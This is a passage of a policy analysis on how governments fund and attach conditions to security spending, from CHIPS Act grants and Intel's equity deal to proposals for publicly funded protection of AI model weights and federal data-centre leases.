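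Justice Department grant programmes address the town's problem by letting recipients document that they cut their budgets for a reason other than the grant, such as a fall in revenue. This doesn't catch the company, because its budget never fell. An auditor could catch it using a spending plan that its board approved before the grant was announced, but a company that expects to apply for grants can keep its written plans modest.

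Matching requirements have a similar weakness. Some programmes accept contributions in kind, so a recipient can count the hours of a guard it already employs. Even if those hours are accurately reported, the match adds no security.

### Audits, repayment and security standards

Conditions that protect the money are easier to enforce because they concern things that have already happened. The US government's general grant rules, the Uniform Guidance, require a cost to be necessary, reasonable and connected to the funded project. If an engineer spends half her time on a grant-funded monitoring system and half on the company's products, the grant can pay only half her salary. An auditor can compare the claim with her time records, although the company keeps those records.

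States, local governments, universities and non-profits that spend at least $1 million of federal money in a year must hire an independent auditor. This requirement does not cover for-profit companies, so an agency that funds them has to write its own audit terms.

Requiring repayment helps enforce the other conditions, but it deters a company from breaking them only if the company would gain less than the amount of the grant. A company that received $2 billion and could earn an extra $3 billion by breaking a condition would come out ahead even if it repaid the full grant. To deter it, the government would need to add a penalty or withhold part of the money until the company had done what it promised.

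Conditions on results come closest to what the public wants, provided they cover the right systems. The grant agreement should name the systems that the standard covers, because otherwise a company might get a security certificate for a small office network while its valuable data is on another. Announced tests also let a company prepare just for the week of the test. Incident reports are useful for learning about attacks, but a company that might lose money for reporting a breach has a reason not to look for one. Penalising concealment is therefore safer than penalising the breach itself.

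### What the CHIPS Act asked of chipmakers

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is the fullest American example of conditions on public money for rich companies. It offered $39 billion to companies that build or expand semiconductor factories in the United States. The money was mainly for production rather than security, but officials faced the same question of what a large company would have done without it.

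NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program*, the Commerce Department's call for applications, required a company to show that the money would lead to investments that would not otherwise occur. Officials would examine the company's financial model, expected cash flow and estimated rate of return, and then negotiate an amount. They expected most direct grants to cover 5 to 15 percent of a project's capital costs and planned to pay as the company reached agreed milestones. This tests additionality more seriously than a fixed match does, but a company could still present an overly pessimistic forecast to make a profitable factory look as if it needed help.

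Profit sharing partly corrected for that. Recipients of more than $150 million had to give the government part of any cash flow that exceeded their projections by an agreed margin, according to ITPro's *Chipmakers receiving CHIPS Act funding ordered to share profits with US government*. A company that forecast low profits might receive a larger grant, but it would be more likely to owe the government a share of its profits. This would be hard to copy in government grants for security, because security produces few profits of its own to compare with a forecast.

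The act also generally barred recipients from expanding semiconductor manufacturing in a "foreign country of concern", a group that includes China and Russia, for ten years after an award. Under NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the company and the department record the capacity of each existing factory in the award agreement. If a Chinese factory can process 1 million silicon wafers a year, the company may add production lines that raise this by up to 50,000, or 5 percent. Exceptions for older kinds of chips include one for new factories if at least 85 percent of their output, by value, goes into products used in the local market.

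The company must notify the department before any significant expansion in such a country, even if it thinks an exception applies. It also must not do joint research with certain foreign organisations, or license technology to them, if the technology raises national security concerns. The company can lose its entire award if it breaks either restriction.

Writing the starting capacity into the agreement avoids later arguments about the baseline, but it does not prevent evasion. One commenter on the draft rule warned that China could easily set up small research organisations that only looked independent. In response to a related concern, NIST made recipients responsible for the research deals of companies that they control or that share their owner. The rule also defined a "material expansion" as an increase at an existing factory, which left the treatment of new factories unclear. An amendment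 three months later brought them within the definition (Federal Register, 2023).

Other conditions served broader social aims. Companies seeking large awards had to provide plans for affordable childcare for factory and construction workers, and all applicants had to commit to training and to jobs for disadvantaged people. Some of these measures could help a factory find staff. But each requirement also made the grant less valuable to the company, so the government had to offer more money or reduce its other demands.

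### Intel's grants become a government stake

In August 2025 the Trump administration replaced many of the conditions on Intel's funding with part-ownership of the company. Intel announced that the government would buy a 9.9 percent stake for $8.9 billion, at $20.47 a share. All of the money came from earlier awards, with $5.7 billion from CHIPS grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

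Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its filing to investors about the deal, describes the shares as a condition for the department to release the money. So Intel, which had negotiated the grant in 2024, had to give up part of its ownership in 2025 to collect the rest.

In return, according to a second filing, also titled *Form 8-K* (2025), the department dropped the remaining project milestones, the profit-sharing requirement and any workforce conditions that the law did not require. It kept the limits on expansion in China and on foreign research, and Intel may still have to repay the awards if it breaks them. Intel also cannot spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, but that restriction is weak on its own because the grant frees other cash for shareholders.

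To receive the $5.7 billion, Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, almost exactly the total of the CHIPS grants it had been awarded. Under the original call for applications, the department expected to pay no more than about 15 percent of a project's cost, so a grant of that size would normally have accompanied at least $52 billion of investment. Intel may have spent far more than it certified, and it says it is investing more than $100 billion in American sites. But the government gave up its power to withhold the next payment if Intel stopped building.

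The government's stake in Intel gives it little control. It has no board seat or special right to information, and it must generally vote as the board recommends. Its main remaining means of influence is a five-year warrant, a right to buy more shares at a fixed price. If Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. At a share price of $100, that right would be worth about $19 billion, mostly at the expense of Intel's other shareholders, but at $25 it would be worth only $1.2 billion. The warrant is therefore the weakest deterrent to a sale when Intel is struggling and has the most reason to sell.

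Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 percent by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). At that price, the full stake would be worth more than $40 billion. Chip shares in general had also risen sharply. The gain compensates taxpayers for the grant, but it is not evidence that Intel built anything it would not have built anyway. The distinction matters even more for security, because a government could profit greatly from shares in a company whose defences never improved.

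Intel warned its investors that other agencies might also try to turn their grants into shares, and that government ownership could bring new restrictions abroad, where Intel made 76 percent of its sales. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which the government often took stakes in exchange for money originally meant to come without them. By November 2025 the Commerce Department was giving notice that it might expect equity from applicants for new research funding, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025). A company that knows this beforehand can decide whether the money is worth it, but Intel had already made its plans.

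### The proposed stake in OpenAI

The idea of public ownership has since spread to AI developers, though mostly as a way to share profits. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* summarises a Financial Times report from early July 2026 that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that every leading American developer contribute the same share of its equity to a public fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion.

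Altman had reportedly raised the idea with President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported in June that Bessent wanted to use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further with a bill to take 50 percent of the voting shares of American AI companies.

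The talks reported in July were at an early stage, and a deal would probably have needed an act of Congress. Reuters reported that it was unclear whether other companies would agree (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). Microsoft and Meta executives had responded coolly to the general idea in June, according to Mueller.

OpenAI's proposal differs from the Intel deal because the government would not be paying for the shares with a grant. Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) lists equity in exchange for federal funding as a separate option. A security subsidy could use that option, and the developer would give the government shares worth as much as the help it receives. This would answer part of the complaint about giving public money to rich companies, but the agreement would still need separate terms on security.

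Ownership also gives a regulator a reason to be lenient with the company. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by 1 percent, a government with a 5 percent stake would lose about $426 million. Axios pointed out that the government would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of OpenAI's models. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Reuters that copying the Intel deal would shift the government's attention from the public interest to its investment. Nonvoting shares would not solve this, since they lose value too. Putting the shares in an independent fund would help only if the officials who write the rules did not depend on the fund's returns.

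### Immigration terms on security grants

Grant conditions can change even in programmes that states and cities have used for decades. In spring 2025, DHS revised its standard terms to require recipients to cooperate with federal immigration enforcement. The new terms covered grants outside immigration programmes, including those for disaster relief and protection against terrorism.

A group of states led by Illinois sued in federal court in Rhode Island. In September 2025 Judge William Smith ruled in *Illinois v. FEMA* that the conditions were unlawful. Congress can attach conditions to federal money, but under the Constitution they must be clear, relate to the programme's purpose and leave states a real choice. Smith found that these conditions were vague, had little to do with most of the grants and put improper pressure on the states, because the states relied on the money and could not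 replace it from their own budgets. He also found that DHS had not reasonably explained why it applied the terms so widely.

DHS then put the terms into new award documents anyway, with a note that they would take effect if a higher court lifted the order. In October, Smith told the department to remove them. In a separate case, some of the same states challenged DHS's late decision to cut their homeland security grants by about $233 million in total. Judge Mary McElroy ruled in December 2025 that those cuts were also unlawful.

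Trial judges issued both rulings, which an appeals court can overturn, and Smith's order covered only the states that had sued, so recipients elsewhere could still face the same terms. Even the plaintiffs who won spent months unsure of the money. A city that pays its security analysts from a grant cannot easily wait for a court, so it may accept terms it thinks are illegal or avoid hiring analysts with federal money.

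Private companies have less protection than states, because some of the constitutional limits exist to protect state governments. A company's best defence is a contract that fixes the main terms for the life of the project. Intel had such a contract and still renegotiated it, so the legal rights of a company that needs the next payment may protect it less than they seem to.

### Security in exchange for faster data centres

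Grants have little influence on companies that already have plenty of cash. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that the government instead help AI companies build faster. Its plan would create "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build AI computing clusters that use at least 5 gigawatts of power, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce. The government would speed up environmental permits, help finance new power plants and give builders priority for scarce equipment such as gas turbines and transformers. In return, the companies would commit to security strong enough to resist foreign states.

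The extra speed would offset the competitive disadvantage that Nevo described. Suppose strong security for a new data centre costs $500 million, and the zone lets the centre open six months early. If the centre earns $3 billion a year, those six months are worth about $1.5 billion. The developer would gain about $1 billion by accepting the terms, and the government would get the security without paying for it.

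However, the bargain leaves others worse off. If a data centre moves to the front of the queue for transformers, an ordinary utility waits longer for its own. Shorter environmental reviews may also leave neighbours with more pollution or noise. The bargain also works only while fast permits are scarce, because the government can't offer them as an incentive if everybody gets them.

Deciding what to demand is harder. The plan names several existing standards, including the Defense Department's highest cybersecurity level for contractors and the government's strictest general requirements for cloud services. But the Institute for Progress accepts that these would not fully protect AI data centres against the most capable attackers, so a company could pass every audit and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence agency. The institute therefore wants the government to help directly with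 security design, staff screening, monitoring and attempted break-ins.

The agreement would also have to cover every site that holds the model weights. A developer might train a model in a well-guarded zone and then serve its customers from copies of the weights in a dozen ordinary data centres, where a thief could steal them more easily. Terms that bind only the owner of the building would not address this risk, particularly where the developer is a tenant.

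Timing is another problem, because the government can't take back a fast permit once the data centre is running. It could follow the original CHIPS approach and release its help in stages, providing the last share of power or financing only after independent testers have tried to break in. Leasing federal land gives the government longer-lasting leverage, since it remains the landlord.

### Strict terms and take-up

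Stricter conditions usually produce more security per dollar, but fewer companies accept them. For example, a government offering $1 million each to 100 companies could choose between three sets of terms.

| Terms | Companies that accept | Public cost | Security added | Added per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Checks on planned spending | 60 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 |
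| The same checks, plus yearly break-in tests and repayment for failure | 20 | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |

*Invented figures. Costs and added security are in millions of dollars.*

The strictest terms add the most security per dollar, while the middle terms add the most security overall. If the government had only $20 million to spend, the strictest terms would seem the obvious choice, because the middle terms would add only $14 million of security for the same money.

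How much a grant improves security depends on which companies accept its conditions. A company that already meets most of a demanding standard can take a $1 million grant at little extra cost, while one that would need $3 million of work to reach the standard may decline. Strict conditions can therefore attract the companies that need help least, and the grant may then improve security less than officials expect.

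In the earlier spending model, a company that spends z million dollars on security has a yearly breach risk of 0.25/(1 + z). Suppose the strict terms attract 20 companies that already spend $9 million each, and each adds $900,000. Their risk falls from 2.5 percent to about 2.3 percent, which prevents roughly 0.04 breaches a year across the group. If the middle terms attract 20 companies that spend only $1 million each, and each adds $700,000, their risk falls from 12.5 percent to 9.3 percent, which prevents about 0.65 breaches a year, or about 16 times as many. The strict terms would be the better choice if a breach at one of the well-defended companies did more than 16 times as much harm, which is possible if they are much larger.

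Real programmes show that terms affect take-up, but rarely show by how much. FERC offered a small reward with heavy paperwork and received no applications for more than a year. Port areas left more money unassigned when they had to provide matching funds. Finland also required companies to match its grants, but far more applied than it could support. Generous grants can carry demanding terms that would deter applicants from small ones.

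Fixed costs explain much of the difference between large and small recipients. If audits and reports cost $200,000, they consume a fifth of a $1 million grant but only 0.4 percent of a $50 million one. Scaling the terms to the size of the award reduces this problem. The CHIPS programme reserved profit sharing for awards above $150 million, and the general grant rules exempt small recipients from the independent audit. A security programme could require receipts and one simple test from a small company, and yearly penetration tests and a baseline agreed in advance from a large one.

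Grant conditions bind only the companies that take the money. This matters most where only a few companies hold something worth stealing. If four out of five developers accept a strict security agreement and the fifth declines, a foreign state can concentrate on the fifth. The government would then have to offer that developer something it values more than cash, or legally require all five to adopt the security measures.

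## Proposals for public funding of security at AI developers

Several proposals for AI would spend public money on security tools that the government publishes for everyone, background checks, break-in tests and intelligence about foreign spies. A developer could use the published tools even if it turned down a strict security agreement. The most detailed proposal, Nevo's 2025 plan, describes a two-to-three-year national effort to make SL5 security possible. The White House would lead it, and at least half a dozen agencies would do the work.

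The plan would develop the tools now and leave open whether developers must use them. The country could then raise security quickly if AI became critical to national defence. This uncertainty about use strengthens the case for public money, because a company has little reason to pay for a tool it may never need. However, the tools would improve security only once installed, and Nevo does not settle whether the government would require installation, reward it or leave it to the companies.

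### Shared and company-specific security

A security measure is shared if a second developer can use it at little extra cost without leaving less for the first. For example, a program that finds flaws in widely used software is shared, but a guard is not, because a guard cannot watch two companies' buildings at once.

Suppose a program for finding security flaws costs $60 million to develop and is worth $20 million to each of five developers. None of them will pay for it alone, although it is worth $100 million to them together, so government funding for it is unlikely to replace private money. But if guards cost one developer $20 million and save it $30 million, the developer will hire them without a grant, and a grant would only raise its profits.

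The public may still have a reason to pay for extra guards, because a theft could also hurt outsiders, but as usual the government would have to work out what the developer would have spent anyway. Developers spend too little on shared research even if a theft would hurt only them.

Some shared tools don't need public money, because a security firm can develop them and charge every customer. Government funding adds the most when anyone can copy the result, when the only likely buyers are a few AI developers, or when the work depends on classified knowledge.

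### The items in Nevo's plan

| Item | Proposed agency | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for auditing software | National Security Agency (NSA), with CISA | All developers |
| Software rewriting and mathematical checking | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | All developers |
| Research on tamper-resistant hardware | National Science Foundation and DARPA | All, if the design suits several kinds of chip |
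| Test sites for AI hardware | CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | All, though each test mainly helps one manufacturer |
| Map of the AI supply chain | Commerce Department | All developers |
| Staff screening | CISA, with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | All share the method; each check mainly helps one employer |
| Break-in tests | NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA | Mainly the company tested |
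| Threat intelligence | Intelligence agencies | All, except for warnings about one company |

Nevo also wants secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

Most of the software work is shared. A leading developer's code can run to billions of lines, too many for people to check by hand. The NSA would improve methods for finding flaws and pass them to AI developers and large cloud companies. DARPA would build on TRACTOR, an existing programme that translates C code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. DARPA would also make it practical for organisations without specialists to use formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification.

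Repairs to open-source software would also help every developer that uses it, while an audit of one developer's private code would mainly help that developer. The government could therefore fund the methods and the open-source repairs, and leave each developer to pay for audits of its own code.

Staff screening is harder to classify. A developer cannot search intelligence records to check whether a job applicant works for a foreign spy service, so government screening provides something the company can't buy. Mitch and colleagues describe a simple version in which a company submits names and receives a pass or fail for each. A former programme checked chemical plant staff against a terrorism watchlist and found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Each check mainly helps one employer, although the worker's next employer would also benefit if it could use the result. The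 government could use public money to set up the system and charge a fee for each check.

Full security clearances would suit AI companies less well. They are open only to US citizens, and the speaker in *Security* considered the process too slow for an industry with many foreign staff. Lighter checks could cover foreigners, but they would need new legal authority, and an innocent person could lose a job because of an outdated record.

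Break-in tests are the most company-specific item, because a team testing one developer cannot test another at the same time. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which government teams use secret software flaws, physical intrusion and an insider's login details. Mitch and colleagues describe a CISA test of one federal agency that took about eight months. At that pace, testing five developers every quarter would occupy more than 13 teams. The government's teams are already short of staff, and CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025.

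Several developers already test their own defences or hire outsiders to do it, so a free government test could replace one they would have paid for. A government test adds the most when the testers use classified knowledge of how foreign states break in. The government can also help other organisations by publishing the common weaknesses it finds without naming the companies tested. The NSA and CISA did this in 2023 after testing a number of large organisations.

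Sending threat intelligence to five developers costs little more than sending it to one. An agency can write a "tearline", a version of a secret report that leaves out how the agency learned the information. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much technical detail that companies can get elsewhere, and too little about the broader threat. Intelligence on whether a foreign state is trying to steal model weights would be more useful, because it could change how much a company spends on security.

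The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* proposes designating AI a critical infrastructure sector and putting one agency in charge of helping it. The model is the Energy Department programme through which electric utilities share information about threats. Developers would have a clear place to report suspicious activity, but the agency would still need staff who understood AI companies.

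### A device for one company's chips

Suppose the government funds a device that stops anyone from copying model weights out of a chip's memory. If the device works only with chips from a manufacturer that supplies every developer, it protects all of them, but the manufacturer may not need a subsidy because it can charge developers for the device. If the device works only with chips that one developer designs for its own use, other developers gain only whatever lessons the project publishes.

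Splitting the project can help. Suppose a general design costs $30 million and fitting it to one company's chips costs another $20 million. The government could pay for the general design, require its publication, and leave the rest to the company. The company would then have a reason to describe some of the fitting work as general research, much as a tax credit would encourage it to relabel engineering as security. One check would be to ask engineers at a rival chipmaker whether they could build the device from the published design.

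Who owns the results also determines whether they are shared in practice. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposes that DARPA and the National Science Foundation lead a research consortium with companies and universities. Companies would contribute computing and access to their models. They would keep full rights to sell the results, and the government could use them for its own purposes. Unless the agreement also gave rival companies a licence, public money could produce a general design that only one company was allowed to sell. As an alternative, Kraprayoon suggests a patent pool, which would let companies use all the pooled patents under a single agreement.

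For work with clear technical goals, Kraprayoon also suggests advance market commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product if someone develops it. This could suit a system for securing a large cluster of AI chips. Taxpayers would pay nothing if nobody built one that worked. But the government would have to specify in advance what counts as secure, which is difficult when the attackers are foreign states that keep changing their methods.

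Some hardware may also be hard to share because it is sensitive. Nevo notes that the US government has previously withheld some anti-tamper technology for this reason. A government might let a few vetted manufacturers use such technology, but publishing the design could help attackers defeat it.

### Lowering the cost for everyone

Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, argues that the main drawback of strong security at an AI company is delay, because some research takes longer when fewer employees can reach the model weights. Competition therefore leads companies to add protection gradually. Brundage thinks governments and companies could reduce this delay by developing tools together and publishing the results.

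He has two priorities. The first is confidential computing, which isolates data inside a chip so that even someone with access to the machine cannot read it. He thought existing versions could not handle production-size models and needed much more testing. The second is open-source software that lets employees use and adjust a model without being able to copy its weights. Companies would still have to adapt this software because their chips and other software differ.

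The savings from sharing could be large. Suppose a secure access system costs $100 million to design and $20 million for each of five developers to adapt, and each developer values it at $60 million. None of them would spend $120 million to build its own. If the government spent $100 million on the design and published it, each developer would spend $20 million to adapt it, adding $100 million of private spending in total.

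The developers could also do this without the government. If each paid a fifth of the design cost, its total bill would be $40 million, still less than the system is worth to it. But each would rather let the others pay and use the published design for free. The government could instead organise the project and pay only part of the cost, perhaps on the condition that each developer commits to installing the result.

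Competition law may also discourage joint work. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (June 2026), Latta, a member of Congress, proposed an exemption for organisations that share information or assistance to reduce AI security risks. Mitch and colleagues note that developers already exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But sharing warnings is much cheaper than jointly developing a new chip, so this is weak evidence that developers would fund the expensive research themselves.

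Brundage recommends concentrating on model weights because they are large files that few people need to handle directly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If a data centre limited outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy it. A popular chatbot's ordinary answers may exceed that limit, so Brundage also suggests allowing only approved kinds of data through. An employee can reveal an important research idea in a sentence or two, so Brundage expects that protecting most such secrets would cost too much.

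Shared tools would reduce delays caused by awkward software more than delays caused by security rules. If two people must approve every transfer of model weights, someone will sometimes have to wait for the second person, however good the software is.

### Government contracts and voluntary cooperation

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a public-private partnership with a different purpose. Companies would help governments assess what terrorists or hostile states could do with the most advanced AI, and develop countermeasures. The government would pay for this work through contracts, some long enough to justify large investments without depending on each year's budget.

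This direct funding would buy a service that the companies have little commercial reason to provide, so most of the work would probably not happen without it. The work would also use scarce staff and computing power that the companies could otherwise use for their own products. A contract could require the company to protect the models involved, but the government should specify whether this covers every copy of the weights or only the copy used for its work.

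Zelikow and colleagues also discuss indirect financial support. Governments that rely on a few companies for defence have an interest in whether those companies make profits and attract investors. A government that provides capital can ask for more say over how a company handles risk. But the company doesn't have to spend any of the money on security, and the Intel deal shows that even a large public stake can bring little control. Indirect support is therefore the weakest kind of support for hardening in their design, unless it comes with specific security terms.

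They also argue that companies should not be able to use public support to gain an unfair advantage over competitors. Shared research carries less of this risk if every developer can use it on the same terms. Paying for one company's guards, or giving it a long contract, could help it take business from a rival that receives nothing.

Mitch and colleagues' options for cooperation without mandates cost less and mostly produce security that developers can share. One option is to write better standards. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 security measures from RAND's levels SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. Several measures, including some newer ways of protecting stored weights, had no detailed standard. Researchers could build prototypes and publish what they learned, and NIST could turn the results into standards for the whole industry. If NIST moved too quickly,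 though, it might standardise methods that later proved poor.

The researchers also suggest purple teaming, a gentler form of break-in test. Government testers work openly with the company's defenders, who watch each attack and learn how to detect it. This could reassure a company that is nervous about letting the government into its network, but it is a less realistic test of whether the defenders would notice a real intruder.

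All of these options let companies decide how much security to adopt. Mitch and colleagues therefore expected cooperation alone to produce less security than any of the three systems of common standards they examined, although it would also burden companies the least.

### What developers have requested and promised

In March 2025, according to Mitch and colleagues, Anthropic asked the US government for AI security standards, including some for confidential computing. It also asked for faster security clearances for people in the industry, and for classified and unclassified channels to exchange information with intelligence agencies. Developers could not easily buy any of these with grant money. Standards and most intelligence would help every developer, while clearances would mainly help the companies whose staff received them.

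Zelikow and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenAI's proposals included special economic zones with faster permits for AI infrastructure, and a law to speed up the building of power lines. These measures would help companies expand, but would improve security only if the government required better security in return.

The companies' security promises were modest in 2025. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2, the level for stopping opportunistic criminals, for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Nevo also found that OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

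A company may have stronger defences than it publicly promises, so its published commitments are a poor baseline for a subsidy. A government that paid a developer to go from SL2 to SL3 might be paying for work the developer had already done.

### What governments had funded by December 2026

Congress has assigned a good deal of work on AI security but provided little money for it. The annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the military and intelligence agencies, became law in December 2025 with two relevant sections. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) directs the NSA to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The NSA may work with companies that volunteer and may provide computing resources for joint work on safety and security, but the section does not specify an amount of funding.

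The other, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), orders the Pentagon to write security requirements for companies that develop, store or host its AI systems. The requirements cover model weights, and the strictest must provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. The Pentagon must identify how it will fund the plan, but the law does not specify how much of the cost contractors should bear. A contractor could try to recover the cost by charging the Pentagon more, in which case taxpayers would fund that company's security without a grant programme.

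The clearest appropriation is for standards and research. *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Congress's fiscal 2026 spending bill directs $55 million to AI work at NIST, including $10 million for its AI standards centre. This is mostly shared work, but only part of it concerns hardening. The full $55 million is well below the $95 million that DHS offered in port security grants the same year. Kraprayoon's proposed fellowship for AI security and reliability researchers would alone cost about $40 million a year.

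DARPA's TRACTOR programme may eventually help AI developers too, although it is meant for C software in general. Its results would be shared, but developers would still have to replace their own vulnerable code.

The executive branch has concentrated on testing models before their release. President Trump signed an order on June 3, 2026 that called for a testing framework, and officials previewed a voluntary version to companies in August (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). The administration had not published the framework as of mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Such tests can show that a model is dangerous enough to need strong protection, but they do not provide it.

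Intelligence support appears to have gone further. In December the NSA said it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that were "actively targeting" them (Lotz 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). This work resembles the intelligence part of Nevo's plan. A week before the NSA's statement, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher 2026) argued that the government should treat frontier developers' security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. The government could meet that responsibility by paying for security, requiring it, or both.

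Congress may provide more help, but the main bills are unfinished. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a draft from June, includes support for maintainers of critical open-source software, which would pay for shared security directly, and a report on the security of model weights. The fiscal 2027 defence spending bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a committee draft in mid-November.

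Britain targets individual companies more directly by paying for small AI developers' Cyber Essentials certificates. This may help a start-up that has neglected basic protections, but the largest developers are too big to qualify, and meeting the certificate's requirements would not stop a determined foreign state.

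## Federal sites and government-hosted computing for AI

A government can subsidize an AI developer in kind by charging it less than the market rate to use government supercomputers, guards, cleared staff, or land with power lines. If an agency charges $400,000 a year for land that would rent for $1.2 million, the company gains as much as it would from a yearly grant of $800,000, although that sum may not appear in any budget.

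The US government has considered three arrangements for AI computing. In a land lease, a company builds and runs its own data centre on federal property. In model hosting, a government laboratory runs a company's model on a government-owned computer. Both are already under way. The third, still a proposal, is a purpose-built secure data centre that the government would own and run together with companies.

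### Five sites for private data centres

President Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure in January 2025, days before leaving office. It required the Defense and Energy Departments each to find at least three federal sites where companies could build large AI data centres at their own expense. In return, the companies would have had to follow security standards that covered model weights as well as buildings, and help assess the national security risks of models developed there. In July 2025 President Trump replaced it with an order on faster permits, financing and land that left out those security terms.

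The Energy Department had listed 16 possible sites that April. The day after Trump's order, it chose four of them, according to its announcement, *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*. It later reached a deal at a fifth site, Portsmouth in Ohio. By late 2026, the results were mixed.

| Site | Developer | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | None announced | Department had expected to choose in December 2025 |
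| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Department turned down the proposals for now |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra supplying power | Partnership announced in July 2026; lease unfinished in August |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | Chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SoftBank and its subsidiary SB Energy | Partnership announced in March 2026; lease unfinished in August |

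Paducah and Portsmouth are former uranium enrichment plants. At Paducah, the companies plan to spend more than $100 billion of private money on a 1.8-gigawatt campus, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reports that about 1.2 of the 1.8 gigawatts would power computing. The Portsmouth plan includes 10 gigawatts each of data centres and new power generation, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026).

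At Savannah River, which once made plutonium for nuclear weapons, the contractor Amentum hopes to build a 1-gigawatt data centre (World Nuclear News, *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*, 2026). The reason the Oak Ridge proposals failed is less obvious. Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* quotes an official who said only that the Department of Energy was concentrating on completing the Paducah and Portsmouth leases.

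The Department of Energy does not appear to have published the rent for any of these sites, but its invitations to developers show how it planned to set rents. For Idaho, it wanted rent mainly in cash but let applicants offer goods or services, according to McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues' *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (2025). For Oak Ridge, the department's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) gave the most weight to the return to the government and the applicant's financial strength. Security was not one of its five main selection factors.

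Both invitations required projects to be viable without government money. A viable project can still receive a subsidy through cheap land, but the subsidy probably adds nothing, because the company would have built its data centre anyway.

The armed forces are also leasing land for data centres, with Army leases running up to 50 years, according to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026). The Air Force wants cash at the market rate, while the Army accepts payment in kind (CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission*). Cash is easier to check against the market rate. If a company pays with computing time that it values at $5 million a year, but the base would have paid only $1 million for it, the two sides could disagree in good faith about whether the rent is below the market rate.

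### What a lease is worth to the company

Cheap rent is only part of the subsidy. The full value is:

subsidy = (market rent − rent paid) + guarding saved + permitting saved − cost of the terms

Suppose a developer leases 200 acres of federal land for ten years and builds a data centre that earns $200 million a year after running costs. The table shows the value of the lease, ignoring interest. All figures are invented.

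| Item | Assumption | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Rent discount | Market rent is $1.2 million a year; the company pays $0.4 million | +8 |
| Guarding saved | Government patrols replace $2 million a year of private guards | +20 |
| Permitting saved | The data centre opens three months earlier | +50 |
| Approvals and inspections | $1 million a year | −10 |
| Restoring the land | One payment at the end | −15 |
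| Government access | Computing and staff time worth $2 million a year | −20 |
| Dependence on the host | A 5 percent chance of losing the site, at a cost of $300 million | −15 |
| Net subsidy | | +18 |

*Millions of dollars over ten years.*

The rent discount is the most visible part of this subsidy but also the smallest. The company would still be $10 million better off if it paid full market rent. The three months saved matter much more. Without them, the lease would leave the company $32 million worse off, and it should build on private land instead.

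How much time a federal site saves is uncertain. Signing a lease is a federal decision, so the Energy Department must first review its environmental effects. A data centre on private land may not need a federal review. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* reports that the department told applicants for the Idaho site it would make liberal use of exemptions with short review times. However, part of that benefit is just the removal of a delay that exists because the land is federal.

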